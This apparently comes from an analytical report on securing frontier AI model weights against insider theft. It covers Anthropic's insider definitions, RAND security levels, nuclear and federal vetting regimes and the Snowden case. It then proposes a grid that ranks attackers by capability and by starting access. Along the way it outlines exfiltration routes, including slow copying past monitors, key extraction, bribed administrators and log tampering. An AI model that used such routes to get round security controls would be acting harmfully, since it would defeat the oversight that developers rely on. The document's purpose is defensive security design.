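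Neither side could settle the argument from the text. Under another footnote, where the wording is unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic follows the judgment of its chief executive or its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, and aims to clarify the wording in its next update. An outsider therefore can't be sure what the promise covers until the company explains it.

### The 2026 versions

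Karnofsky said he would argue for the next version to clarify or revise the definition. The next version was Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on February 24. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. Earlier versions specified the protections required at each level of capability, and Anthropic had committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not provide them in time. The new version relies on published safety goals and on Risk Reports, in which Anthropic estimates the risk from all the models it has deployed.

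Anthropic's update page has short notes on versions 3.0 to 3.3, and none of them mentions insiders. In the note on version 3.1, the company says readers had asked for clearer wording on two points, its research threshold and its freedom to pause development. The notes are only summaries, so they could have left out a change to the insider definitions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, includes an appendix about ASLs, as version 3.0 did. In these notes, Anthropic announces neither the clarification Karnofsky hoped for nor a decision to keep the old wording.

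### What a usable definition has to specify

Habryka suggested three ways to fix the policy. He preferred an explicit exception for major cloud providers. Failing that, he wanted Anthropic to replace "insider" with another word for the people it meant to exclude, or at least to define the term. Any of these changes would help settle whose staff the policy covers. The policy would still need an exact definition of access, because two Anthropic engineers may differ in what they can do with the weights.

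One employee may be able to read the weights, another to copy them, a third to run code on them through a restricted interface, and a fourth to unplug the machine that stores them. All four arguably have access to a system that processes model weights. A definition that treats them alike can't help a company decide which of them to watch most closely. RAND's caps are more useful for this because they separate people by what they are allowed to do.

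The definition also covers anyone who "can request" time-limited access. If any employee can fill in a request form, then every employee counts as a sophisticated insider. Anthropic presumably meant people whose requests would have a real chance of approval, but the footnote does not include that condition.

The two definitions also overlap. A researcher without access is a basic insider, but if she can request access, she is also a sophisticated one. Someone whose manager obtained a day's access for him, but who can't request it himself, is neither. These may be drafting slips, but a security team that sorted its staff by the footnote would have to decide which tier each of these people belongs in.

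However, the ability to request access does belong in the definition. Replacing standing access with temporary permissions makes theft harder, but an employee who can get permission whenever he asks could still take the weights during an approved session. Anthropic's wording keeps him in the higher tier, while a definition based only on current access would move him to a lower one whenever his permission expired.

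The footnote is less useful for employees who could get the weights without permission. The recruiter in the earlier example would remain a basic insider even after AI made her able to get them, because she had not been given access and had no right to request it. That may be acceptable in a public promise, since Anthropic said it would guard against basic insiders, but a security team that relied on the definition would have no reason to watch her more closely.

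A clearer definition could build on Snyder's count of how many people must act. For example, a company might put anyone who, acting alone, could obtain a usable copy of the weights in its top tier, regardless of employer. The next tier would contain people who would need one other person to approve a request or make a mistake. Everyone else with legitimate access to the company's systems or buildings would go in the lowest tier. The cloud technician's tier would then depend on whether the machine protects the weights from someone who can open it, which engineers can test. The company would also have to tell at least a regulator or an outside reviewer which tiers its promise covers and roughly how many people are in each.

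Karnofsky came to think the policy was already too detailed, because a company can't know in advance which protections will matter most as its understanding of the threats changes. That is a good reason to leave particular security measures out of a long-term commitment, but it is less persuasive for the definition of an insider, because Anthropic could change its security measures as often as needed without changing whose thefts it had promised to prevent.

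## Nuclear and government security, where people are ranked by post

Nuclear regulators' rules cover anyone who can reach sensitive areas or systems, regardless of employer, which avoids the dispute Anthropic had over its cloud providers' staff. Regulators also rank people largely by post, meaning the job a person holds and the access that comes with it. The US government ranks many of its jobs in a similar way, and Microsoft has recommended comparable tiers for computer accounts. None of these schemes relies on the argument that AI has made skill less important.

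### Access, authority and knowledge

The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Preventive and Protective Measures against Insider Threats*, a guide for governments and nuclear operators whose current version dates from 2020, lists three advantages over outsiders, at least one of which every insider has: access to rooms, material, computer systems and information; authority to carry out operations or direct other employees; and knowledge of the facility, from limited to expert. One advantage may be enough. For example, a manager at headquarters with authority but little physical access to a plant could still use that authority to issue a counterfeit delivery order.

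Technical skill is not one of the three. "Knowledge" here mostly means knowledge of a particular plant, such as how to get around its alarms or how its guards respond. Operators should check an applicant's skills, but only to confirm that they can do the job.

The IAEA recommends more frequent and thorough checks for people with more access and authority. In its example, people who administer networks or work with nuclear material rank above those in human resources.

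Motive still matters in the scheme. The operator checks each employee as closely as their post requires, looking for debts, grievances, addiction and anything else that might lead them to steal or give in to blackmail. It uses the findings to decide whether the employee keeps their access. If an employee's circumstances change, the operator can reduce their access until it has reassessed them.

### A network administrator at a US reactor

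The IAEA's guidance isn't binding, but US reactor operators must follow the Code of Federal Regulations' *Personnel access authorization requirements for nuclear power plants*. As of July 2026, the rule covered everyone allowed to enter a plant's protected area without an escort, as well as people whose duties let them affect safety or security electronically, even from outside the plant.

The rule requires stricter review for people in certain roles, including those who manage security, decide who gets access, search for contraband, serve as armed guards or operate the reactor. Another category covers people with access to, extensive knowledge of or administrative control over the plant's digital systems, and explicitly includes network administrators.

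An applicant for a network administrator job first signs a consent form and discloses her personal history. The operator confirms her identity, reads her full criminal and credit records, and speaks to people who know her but are not close relatives. It checks her last three years of employment and contacts every employer from the most recent year. She can review what the operator has collected and correct mistakes.

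Next she takes a psychological test. A psychologist or psychiatrist interviews most applicants only if the test raises a concern, but her post requires an interview whatever her scores. She also has to pass an exam on recognizing worrying behavior in colleagues. A reviewing official then weighs all the evidence and decides whether she is trustworthy and reliable. If the official denies her access, she is entitled to the reasons and an independent internal review, but she gets no access in the meantime.

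Once she starts work, her colleagues must report any behavior that worries them, and she must report any arrest or criminal charge of her own. The official has to reconsider her access on the day that such a report arrives. A supervisor reviews her every year. Other checks recur on a schedule that depends on her post:

| Check | Most people with unescorted access | Network administrator |
|---|---|---|
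| Interview with a psychologist or psychiatrist on applying | Only if the test raises a concern | Always |
| Criminal and credit records | At least every 5 years | At least every 3 years |
| New psychological assessment | None on a regular schedule | At least every 5 years |

If the operator misses one of these deadlines, it must withdraw her access until it has caught up. It must also keep a list of who may enter each vital area, where the most safety-critical equipment is, and a manager must reapprove the list at least every 31 days. Only people who still need to enter the area for their work may stay on it. The list covers only rooms, so it wouldn't show an old network permission she still had.

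If she leaves and applies to another plant within 30 days, she can skip most of the checks. After three years away, she has to start again. Operators share their records. If an operator learns that another plant has denied her access, it can't let her in, even with an escort, unless she passes the full initial process.

The operator considers what she knows about the plant's own systems, because extensive knowledge of them is enough to put someone in the stricter category. It never assesses how good she would be at attacking a computer.

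Another nuclear regulation, reproduced by FindLaw, sorts jobs at some sites that hold special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium) into two classes by the access they require. The higher class covers unescorted work with the material, in vital areas, or in alarm stations, and the lower class covers other unescorted work in protected areas. Some plants that apply under newer licensing rules follow a separate scheme, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Access authorization program for commercial nuclear plants*.

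These requirements may soon change. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposal from June, covers access authorization and would replace many detailed security rules with broader performance goals. It would also reduce random drug testing for most employees, but not for those with critical safety or security functions. The Commission expects the proposal to save at least $561 million over 30 years. The Union of Concerned Scientists objects in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) that the proposal would let owners dramatically weaken their protection against attacks. The Commission does not appear to have issued a final rule by late November.

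### Weapons workers, federal jobs and Microsoft's tiers

The US Department of Energy's Human Reliability Program selects people by post and then reviews their health, behavior and reliability. It covers the most sensitive nuclear jobs, those that give access to nuclear explosives, to the most dangerous categories of nuclear material, or to information about weaknesses in their protection during transport. The department can add other posts whose holders could seriously harm national security. People in these posts need a high-level clearance and must requalify every year. The annual review includes a supervisor's assessment, a medical assessment, a management evaluation and a security review, along with random drug and alcohol tests.

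Federal agencies use a broader system called position designation. An agency assesses a job before it investigates the candidate. It considers how much harm someone could do by misusing the position, then adjusts for factors such as how closely a supervisor controls the work. National security positions have three levels of sensitivity, and the highest is for jobs in which a person could cause "inestimable" damage. Other positions are rated low, moderate or high risk. The designation determines how deeply the government investigates the candidate. In 2022 the government adopted standards that cut the levels of investigation from five to three.

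This system measures potential harm, which is related to access but not the same. A senior official who sets policy may rank high without being able to open any sensitive databases.

Microsoft's administrative tier model applies a similar idea to computers. Tier 0 contains the systems that control everyone's identities and permissions, and the accounts that administer those systems. Tier 1 contains servers and business applications, and Tier 2 contains ordinary users' computers. Administrators must not use a Tier 0 account to log in to a Tier 2 laptop, because an intruder on the laptop could steal the credential and take over the network.

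Anything that controls a Tier 0 system also belongs in Tier 0. If backup software can overwrite the server that stores everyone's permissions, the people who run the backups can control that server. Microsoft's model therefore comes closest of these schemes to a ranking by reach. In 2020 Microsoft replaced it with the "enterprise access model", which extends the same principle to cloud services and calls the highest level the control plane.

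Microsoft's tiers apply to accounts and machines, and one administrator may have a separate account for each tier. The simplest way for a company to rank people is to give each person the tier of the most powerful account they can use or could take over.

| Scheme | What sets the rank | What a higher rank triggers | Whether skill enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA guide | Access and authority | More frequent and thorough checks | Only as local knowledge, one of an insider's advantages |
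| US reactor rule | Access and job function | Compulsory interview, earlier renewal of checks | Only as extensive knowledge of the plant's defenses or networks |
| Human Reliability Program | Access to weapons, material or sensitive information | Yearly requalification, medical review, random tests | No |
| Federal position designation | Harm that someone could do in the post | Deeper background investigation | No |
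| Microsoft's tiers | Control over other systems | Separate accounts, stricter rules for logging in | No |

None of these schemes ranks people by technical skill, so a large organization can run a security program without measuring how well its employees can hack. Skill may still matter, and regulators may have left it out because it is hard to measure. They also vet people to decide whom to trust, and skill doesn't make a person less trustworthy.

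### When the post understates the reach

In 2013 Edward Snowden gave journalists a large collection of secret documents from the US National Security Agency (NSA). He was a contractor who had worked as a system administrator at the agency's site in Hawaii. He had a top secret clearance, so the government had already put him in its highest class for background investigations. Many intelligence analysts had the same clearance but could open only the material they needed for their own subjects. Administrators look after systems that contain other people's material, so Snowden could copy documents unrelated to his duties.

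Snowden may have had access beyond his own permissions. In a February 2014 memo to Congress, the NSA said that a civilian colleague had let him use a digital certificate to open material that his own account could not. The colleague also typed a password at Snowden's computer, and the agency said Snowden captured it. Snowden has denied stealing passwords. If the NSA's account is right, even a complete list of his permissions would have understated what he could access.

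Ranking by post failed here in two ways. His clearance showed which secrets the government was willing to trust him with, but not how many he could access. His rank as a contractor who maintained computers gave little sign that he could obtain more than most senior officials could. Ranking by access would have separated him from analysts with the same clearance.

The case is weaker evidence about skill. The New York Times reported that he had used cheap, widely available software to collect the files automatically, which didn't require an exceptional hacker. But he was a trained technician, so we can't separate skill from access in his case any better than in the cases of engineers accused of stealing from technology companies.

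The reactor rule would handle an administrator like this somewhat better, because it names network administrators as a group that needs closer review. But it would still treat an administrator who looked after the email system the same as one who could change everyone's permissions. A company could correct this by ranking people by job title first, then moving up anyone whose accounts, equipment or control over other people's access gave them greater reach than their title suggested.

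### What doesn't carry over from nuclear material

A nuclear operator can count its material. The IAEA warns that an insider might repeatedly steal amounts too small for the instruments to detect and build up a dangerous quantity. Each theft adds another chance of being caught, because the thief has to falsify records, hide the accumulated material, get past radiation monitors at the exits and avoid discovery at the next inventory.

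An insider can also copy model weights a little at a time. One who got 10 gigabytes a day past a company's monitors would have a complete copy of a 1-terabyte model in 100 days. Copying leaves the original in place, so an inventory would not reveal the theft, and limits on outgoing data have to replace both the inventory and the exit monitor. The IAEA also plans for finding and recovering stolen material, but a company that seized a thief's computer could not be sure it had recovered every copy.

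Deciding which models need the most protection is also harder. Nuclear regulators sort material into three categories by how attractive it is and what someone could do with it in a bomb. Plutonium will be as dangerous next year as it is today, but a model's weights may become less valuable when a better model appears, or more dangerous when somebody finds a new use for them. The posts with access to the model would then have to change rank too, perhaps several times a year.

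Nuclear operators and AI companies also differ in how far they can restrict remote access. The IAEA advises operators not to allow remote access to critical systems, such as those relevant to safety. A company that serves a model over the internet can keep its own staff from accessing the weights, but it can't take the machines that use them offline.

The comparison works better for sabotage. A saboteur doesn't need to carry anything out of a plant, so checks at the exits don't help. The IAEA tells operators to consider sabotage by people who have no direct access to the material or equipment. An AI developer has the same problem with an employee who can't open the weights but can alter the data or code used to train the next model.

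Experience at nuclear sites doesn't prove that close vetting prevents insider attacks, even there. The IAEA acknowledges that preventive measures, including background checks, are hard to evaluate quantitatively. It also finds it hard to plan for insiders who work together, because they can combine their access, authority and knowledge in so many ways.

### What a private company can't check

The larger obstacle for AI companies is legal. A reactor operator has to vet its staff as a condition of running the plant, and the law lets it use fingerprints to obtain a criminal history and find out whether another plant turned an applicant away. An ordinary American employer can buy a commercial background check and call references, but it generally can't search the FBI's criminal records unless a law authorizes it. It also can't ask an intelligence agency whether a foreign government has approached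 an applicant.

US disability law also limits the medical examinations employers can require, which can include psychological tests, and federal law bars most private employers from using lie detectors. The IAEA cautions that national laws may restrict these checks even for nuclear operators. An AI company therefore can't adopt the Human Reliability Program through company policy alone.

Gekker and colleagues treat vetting for access to sensitive AI capabilities as something government and industry still have to build together. They group it with sharing classified intelligence and public funding for security that companies can't justify commercially. But their experts didn't rate vetting among the ten most important areas. They ranked a national strategy to deter theft and sabotage by other countries first, followed by better sharing of information about threats and incidents.

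*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) examined seven American security regimes, including those for the nuclear, chemical and health care industries. It found that an effective regime needs a capable body to lead it, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and enforcement. Where one of these was weak, fewer companies complied and more gaps remained.

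The reactor rule has all four. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission is in charge of it and can take action against an operator that breaks it. The requirements are in the regulations, and the operator has to audit its whole access program about every two years. Contractors who do some of the vetting off site are audited about once a year. An AI company that writes its own security policy has requirements, but it may also interpret them, check its own compliance and decide what happens after a failure.

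Mitch and colleagues describe three possible regimes for AI developers. Congress could require the developers of high-risk models to meet security standards, federal agencies could buy AI only from authorized companies, or the industry could certify its own members. A fourth option has no regime and relies on voluntary cooperation, including wider access for AI developers to the government's personnel vetting programs. They rate this option's overall security benefits as low because companies could choose whether to take part.

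Voluntary access to government vetting would still give companies checks they can't do themselves. It would be most useful for the few people who can copy a model's weights, since no government is likely to investigate every employee of every AI company. But it would only work if companies could accurately identify those people. If a company sent the government a list of senior researchers and left out the contractor who ran its backups, someone who could copy the weights would go unvetted.

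Security clearances would be a poor fit for many AI companies because the US generally grants them only to citizens, and these companies hire researchers from all over the world. The rules for reactor access in the Code of Federal Regulations are a more practical model. They allow a foreign national to have unescorted access, but the operator must verify the person's immigration status and document its attempts to get financial information from abroad. These checks may reveal less about someone who has recently moved to the US, so a company that hired such a person would have to rely more on limiting the access that comes with the job.

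## How the RAND levels would change

A company that carefully limits the access that comes with each job still has to say which attackers its defenses can stop. RAND expresses this as a single number and puts insiders at the third level, alongside crime syndicates. A company could instead use two measures, the attacker's capability and the access the attacker starts with. This scheme combines RAND's classes with the idea of access tiers. RAND has not proposed it, and there is no sign that any company has tried it.

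### A second scale for access

The first change is to take insiders out of OC3. That class would then contain only outside groups comparable to ten experienced professionals, and all five classes would be defined by people, expertise, time and money. Attackers in each class could do everything those in the class below can do, which RAND intended but did not quite achieve.

A separate scale then measures starting access, meaning what a person can do with the weights without breaking a control. Someone breaks a control by exploiting a software flaw, using another person's credential, or defeating a lock or limit. An employee who misuses his own permissions doesn't break one, and neither does an administrator who gives himself a permission that the system lets him give. Four tiers separate the main cases:

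| Tier | What the person can do without breaking a control |
|---|---|
| A1 | Nothing that leads to the weights |
| A2 | Use the weights through an interface that limits how much data comes out |
| A3 | Work with the weights directly, inside an isolated environment |
| A4 | Copy the weights, or change permissions, keys or logs |

The top three tiers resemble the groups that RAND limits to 100, 50 and 20 people at SL3. But RAND's group of 20 contains only people who may copy weights, while A4 also contains those who manage permissions, keys and logs. A company could therefore obey RAND's cap of 20 and still have many more people in A4.

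A1 is the crudest tier because it groups a recruiter who has a badge with a hobbyist hacker on another continent. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The recruiter could leave one on an engineer's desk, while the hobbyist would first have to get into the building. A fifth tier would separate them but give the company more to assess. It is simpler to design the defenses on the assumption that any serious outsider can get an ordinary employee's badge and account.

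One person may also have different access to different copies of a model. RAND considers five environments: training, research, internal use, public service, and copies that another organization runs on its own machines. An engineer might be in A2 for the research copy and A4 for the copy that serves customers. A thief needs only one copy, so the engineer's highest tier should count. If a customer runs the model in its own data center, some of the customer's administrators would be in A4, even though they don't work for the developer.

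### Placing the five employees

Three of the five employees in the earlier example are easy to place. The recruiter is in A1, because she would have to take over someone else's account to get any access to the weights. The research engineer, who uses the weights through a limited interface, is in A2. The cluster administrator is in A4, because he can give himself permission to read the weights and their key. Nobody at that company is in A3, which would include a researcher who edits the weights on a network with no outside connections.

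The executive, who approves copies of the weights but relies on other staff to make them, is harder to place. Approving a copy for a dishonest purpose doesn't break a control, and the staff who make the copy may suspect nothing, so the executive belongs in A4, the highest tier. If the company required a second, independent approval, the executive would have to recruit or deceive another approver and would drop to A1, the lowest tier, even though the job would hardly change.

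The data-center technician can carry off a drive, but its contents are encrypted. Extracting the key from a running machine would break a control, so the technician is in A1. That level is right only while every drive is encrypted. RAND lists extra, less secure copies of sensitive data among its attack vectors. If somebody left an unencrypted copy on one machine, the technician would move to A4, even if no permissions changed.

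An employee who can edit the access logs but can't open the weights belongs in A4 because she can hide a colleague's theft, even though she can't steal anything by herself. People in A4 don't all have the same powers, so a company that claims to be secure against A4 has to be secure against the strongest of them.

The tiers can also include AI agents. An employee who can instruct an agent should take the agent's tier if it is higher than her own.

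### The grid

The two scales form a grid. All five employees start in the OC1 row because none of them is a security professional. The other entries are invented examples.

| Capacity | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Recruiter, technician, hobbyist hacker | Research engineer | Researcher on the isolated network | Cluster administrator, executive |
| OC2 | Lone professional hacker | Engineer who used to be a professional hacker | Researcher who used to be one | Administrator who used to be one |
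| OC3 | Crime syndicate with no help inside | Syndicate that has bribed an engineer | Syndicate that has bribed a researcher | Syndicate that has bribed an administrator |
| OC4 | Intelligence service working from outside | Service whose agent is an engineer | Service whose agent is a researcher | Service whose agent is an administrator |
| OC5 | Top-priority state operation from outside | The same, with an engineer's help | The same, with a researcher's help | The same, with an administrator's help |

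AI moves an attacker to a lower row of this table but leaves him in the same column. An engineer with good advice from an AI model may become as capable as the lone professional in OC2, but his permissions stay the same. In the earlier example, ranking by reach no longer separated the five employees once AI had raised the minimum skill to 8. The grid would still place the recruiter in A1 and the administrator in A4.

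For this to work, the rows need a fixed standard. RAND defines its classes by comparison with imaginary attackers. If those attackers also get better AI models every year, an engineer with AI help would be classed as an amateur again. A company would have to compare attackers with professionals who use the tools of a stated year, such as 2024, when RAND published the classes. The time RAND allows is also a problem, because an OC1 attacker gets several days, but an employee can plan a theft over months of ordinary work.

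### From one number to a pair

With the grid, a company that now claims SL3 would have to say which capacity it can withstand and from which starting access. "OC3 from A1" would mean that it can stop a crime syndicate with no help inside. The claim would also cover weaker attackers with the same access, such as a lone hacker. It would not cover an unskilled administrator, who is OC1 from A4. A full statement therefore needs an entry for each tier, as in these two hypothetical companies:

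| Company | Strongest attacker stopped from A1 | From A2 | From A3 | From A4 | RAND level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | OC3 | OC1 | None | None | SL2 |
| Second company | OC2 | OC2 | OC2 | OC1 | SL2 |

The first company can keep out a syndicate but can't stop its own researchers. The second can stop most of its own staff but can't keep out a syndicate. SL3 requires protection against both syndicates and insiders, so neither company reaches it, and both would have the same label today.

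Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set a precedent for splitting a claim in two by numbering the protection of research ideas separately from the protection of weights. In their example, a company aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its ideas because it thinks attackers are more likely to go after the weights. A pair from the grid describes two features of an attacker instead of two assets.

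The grid also turns RAND's single ranking into a partial order, in which some attackers can't be ranked against each other. One attacker outranks another only if it is at least as high on both scales and higher on at least one. An intelligence service whose agent is an administrator outranks a syndicate with no help inside. But that syndicate can't be ranked against an unskilled administrator, because the syndicate has more capacity and the administrator has more access.

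In nearly a third of the pairs of attackers in the grid, neither outranks the other. The grid's 20 cells make 190 pairs. Each choice of two rows and two columns produces one pair without a ranking, and there are 10 × 6 = 60 such choices.

A company can still decide which of two such attackers to deal with first, but it needs more information, such as how likely each attack is or how much it would cost to stop. RAND used cost this way when it grouped insiders with syndicates.

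### Which scores experts would have to redo

RAND's experts scored 38 attack vectors for five classes, which makes 190 scores. Scoring every cell of the grid would take 760, but many of the existing scores could stay. The scores for hacking by OC1 and OC2 are based on attackers who start outside, so they would fit the A1 column. The A1 scores for attacks that need physical presence would have to be higher, since A1 now includes people with badges.

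All 38 scores for OC3 would need checking, because some may reflect an insider's advantages and would fall once the class no longer included insiders. The score for direct physical access may be one of these.

The largest gap is in the cells for amateurs and lone professionals with access in A2 to A4. Experts would have to give 228 new scores to fill these six cells. Many would be trivial, because an administrator who can copy the weights has no use for a zero-day. The important scores are for an engineer or researcher who is close to the weights but needs one more step, such as finding a badly configured system, an exposed password or a forgotten copy. The simplest method, using permissions the attacker already has, would need a score in every cell.

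For access tiers, the experts would also do better to assume that the insider has already decided to try to steal the weights. RAND's scores combine whether the weakness exists, whether the attacker could exploit it, and whether the attacker would be willing to, given the costs and risks. An employee may be less willing than a foreign gang because the police can find him more easily. If the scores included willingness, a contented administrator would look harmless even though he could copy the weights in minutes.

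Each score also describes a single attempt. RAND warns that the chance of at least one success rises when many attempts are likely. If one employee has a 10 percent chance of getting the weights out, and ten such employees try independently, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one succeeds. A company's claim about a tier is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many people are in that tier.

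Brass-Gershovich and colleagues used a quicker method that might make so many scores manageable. They asked 20 experts to answer yes or no on whether each attack was feasible and whether a company could counter it. They then converted the totals to a five-point scale and compared the two results, which showed where a level was too weak or unnecessarily strong. The same method could work for each cell, though it would need more insider-threat specialists than the two RAND interviewed in 2024.

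### Controls that would start earlier

RAND's rule is to start a defense at the lowest level where the attack is feasible. On the grid, an amateur in A4 can copy the weights almost every time, so the rule would put the defenses against copying at SL1, whereas RAND starts most of them at SL3.

A company with three engineers, all of them administrators, couldn't sensibly run a full insider program. It would be more practical to attach these controls to tiers, so that a company needs them as soon as it claims to be secure against people in that tier:

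| Control | Where it first appears in RAND's levels | When a company would need it on the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Insider-threat program | SL3 | For any claim about A2, A3 or A4 |
| Interfaces that make the weights hard to copy | SL3 | For any claim about A2 |
| Approval by several people for sensitive actions | SL3 | For any claim about A4 |
| Hardware protection for monitoring logs | SL4 | For any claim about A4 |
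| Confidential computing | SL4 | For claims about A1, if technicians outside the company handle the machines |

The change would mainly affect companies at SL2, which have no insider program. They could keep their modest defenses against outsiders and add a few controls for their administrators, without also having to prepare for a crime syndicate. Defenses against very capable outsiders, such as the four independent layers of security at SL4, would stay at their current levels.

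Confidential computing uses special hardware to protect data even while a program is using it. It would help against the technician, whose next step is to extract a key from a running machine. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was an important next step for protecting weights, but in mid-2024 it was not yet ready for everyday use with AI models.

They disagreed about limits on how quickly data can leave a system that holds the weights. Some thought such limits were extremely useful and caused little disruption, while others thought they were ineffective and harmful to normal work. This disagreement matters for A2 because if an ordinary employee can get around the limit, people in A2 pose no less risk than people with direct access, and the company should treat the two tiers as one.

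### Testing from each tier

At SL3, RAND recommends outside testers who have an employee's credentials. Under the grid, the company would have to specify which employee's, because a test with a recruiter's credentials would be very different from one with an administrator's.

A tester with the recruiter's account would try to reach a higher tier. One with the engineer's account would use the research interface as normal and try to extract more data than it should allow. In A3, the tester would try to get a file out of the isolated environment. In A4, the tester can copy the weights, so the test would be whether a second approver refuses or an alarm goes off in time for someone to stop the transfer. At SL4, RAND recommends deliberate attempts to take the weights out. A company could start these earlier and use a dummy file of the same size to avoid risking the real weights.

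The testers' skill should vary as well. A company could give the same credentials to an expert hacker and to an ordinary employee with an AI model. If the employee got nearly as far as the expert, the company could focus less on employees' skill and more on their tier. If the expert got much farther, the company would have reason to watch its most skilled employees more closely than others in the same tier.

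### Outside evaluators as a working example

AI developers already give different levels of access to the outside evaluators they hire to test models for dangerous abilities. These evaluators may need anything from a chat window to the full weights. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) examined the risks of this access in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, written for the British defense institute RUSI. They consulted 39 experts, mostly in three workshops in late 2025.

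They use three levels of access. At the lowest level, an evaluator can only send prompts to the model and read its answers. At the middle level, the evaluator sees some of the model's inner workings and may be able to train it further. At the highest level, the evaluator has full access to the weights, the training data and the design documents. One of their diagrams, much like the grid, plots depth of access against the attacker's sophistication. It also shows routes for attackers who gain deeper access as they go.

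Their main result is a matrix that rates how much each kind of access contributes to each kind of harm. "High" means that the attack would be significantly harder without that access. A selection of the ratings shows why access is difficult to put in a single order:

| Kind of access | Stealing the model | Tampering with the model | Getting past its safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Medium | Not rated | High |
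| Reading the model's internals | High | Not rated | Medium |
| Changing the model's internals | Medium | High | High |
| Using the computers that run the model | Medium | Medium | Low |

Permission to read a model's internals ranks above permission to change them when the concern is theft, but the order reverses for sabotage. Tiers A1 to A4 therefore work only for theft. An engineer who can change training data but never sees the weights would be in A1, though he might belong in the highest tier for sabotage. A company worried about both theft and sabotage would need two sets of tiers.

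Hurel and colleagues also recommend controls that would change an evaluator's tier. An evaluator who inspects the weights in an environment that blocks exports is in A3, but one who can take a copy away is in A4. Their other recommendations include credentials that expire automatically, screening of the evaluator's staff, and a check on the evaluator's own security before access begins. All of these apply to people the developer doesn't employ, whether or not they count as insiders.

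The ratings come from workshops and published research, and Hurel and colleagues call them indicative. Some of the threats are still hypothetical. Google, which develops the kind of models the evaluators test, supported the project. The matrix supports the idea that a company can sort people by kinds of access more strongly than it supports any particular rating.

### Two simpler alternatives

A company that found the grid too elaborate could keep RAND's single scale and move insiders up it, for example to OC4. This would make the scale less strict, because a company doesn't have to defend against a class until it reaches the matching level. With insiders in OC4, a company at SL3 would no longer need an insider program. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 promise in much the same way when it excluded people with access to weight-processing systems.

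Moving insiders down to OC2 would move the program earlier. But OC2 would then include both lone hackers and administrators, making its label as ambiguous as OC3's is now.

The other alternative is to keep RAND's classes and revise the scores as AI improves. RAND expects something like this. Its scores describe what was feasible at the time, and it says the recommended measures will probably need correction. Revising the scores would take little work, and companies' existing commitments would keep roughly the same meaning. If AI enabled amateurs to find zero-days reliably, the score for OC1 would rise and defenses against zero-days would start at SL1.

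Revising the scores works less well for insiders, because each OC3 score reflects only the best attacker in the class. If insiders once had almost no chance of finding a zero-day and AI made them as good at it as the syndicates, the score would stay at 4. Even monthly updates to the table would not show the change that makes access tiers worth considering. RAND's advice to assume that attackers at SL3 have unexpected capabilities would partly make up for this, but only for companies that have reached SL3.

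### Keeping the labels and changing what they mean

A single scale is useful because everyone can put its steps in order. RAND also points out that general security frameworks increasingly let each organization set its own requirements, which can lead to "wildly different conceptions" of robust security. That may be acceptable when only the company's own money is at stake, but a stolen AI model could harm other people.

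The grid would bring some of that confusion back. On RAND's scale, a company can get one of six results, which are SL1 to SL5 or none of them. A grid with a separate entry for each of four tiers has 126 possible results, even assuming that a company can never stop stronger attackers in a higher tier than in a lower one. Customers couldn't easily compare two companies, and a company could advertise its best entry and leave out the rest.

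State recruitment of insiders is another argument for RAND's approach. An intelligence service that can bribe or threaten employees can often choose which column of the grid it starts from. A promise of security against "OC4 from A1" is then weak, because it holds only if the service doesn't recruit anyone. A cautious company would assume that OC4 and OC5 attackers start from A4, which removes the difference between the columns in those two rows. A company with only a few, closely vetted people in A4 might reasonably make a less pessimistic assumption.

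The grid is therefore most useful in its lower-capacity rows, where attackers can't easily buy access and where AI is most likely to change what an employee can do. This suggests a compromise. RAND's five labels could stay, with each one standing for a fixed set of entries. For example:

| Level | Strongest attacker stopped from A1 | From A2 | From A3 | From A4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1 | None | None | None |
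| SL2 | OC2 | OC1 | OC1 | OC1 |
| SL3 | OC3 | OC2 | OC2 | OC2 |
| SL4 | OC4 | OC4 | OC4 | OC4 |
| SL5 | OC5 | OC5 | OC5 | OC5 |

At the revised SL2, a company would have to stop an unskilled administrator. At the revised SL3, it would have to stop an administrator with the skill of a professional hacker, whether that skill came from experience or from an AI model. The levels would be in order again, and a customer could still ask for a single number.

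Under the compromise, SL2 would become more expensive, and some companies that meet it today would no longer do so. SL3 would still not protect against a syndicate that had bribed an administrator, which matters because RAND gives OC3 the same score for bribery as it gives intelligence services. Whoever fixed the entries would have to decide whether to accept that gap or make SL3 much harder to reach.

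### What companies would have to promise

These changes would affect the safety frameworks in which AI companies explain how they will manage the risks of advanced models. Google DeepMind's framework, for example, has recommended security in line with RAND's SL2 for some dangerous capabilities and SL3 or SL4 for others. Google may have strong controls on its own staff, but SL2 would require them only under the revised levels.

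Precise claims would also address a wider weakness in these documents, which is vague wording such as "may consider" and "as appropriate". Such wording makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept a promise. It was one recurring problem in the 12 documents that Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They used 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the scores ranged from 8 to 34 percent. The scores measure the companies' written commitments and can't show how secure the companies are.

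Stelling and colleagues recommend pairing a measurable sign of danger with a measurable level of protection. A claim from the grid could state the level of protection. For example, a company might promise that once a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, its security will stop OC3 from A1 and OC1 from A4. An outside team could test both parts. The assessment also found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clearly explaining why. If a company had published an entry for each tier, a change from "OC1" to "none" under A4 would be hard to overlook.

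Companies may have a reason to avoid such precision. According to Stelling and colleagues, California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own framework, but does not make clear what counts as a violation. A claim that a tester can disprove would be easier to enforce, so a cautious company might promise less. A regulator could prevent this by setting minimum entries for the most dangerous models.

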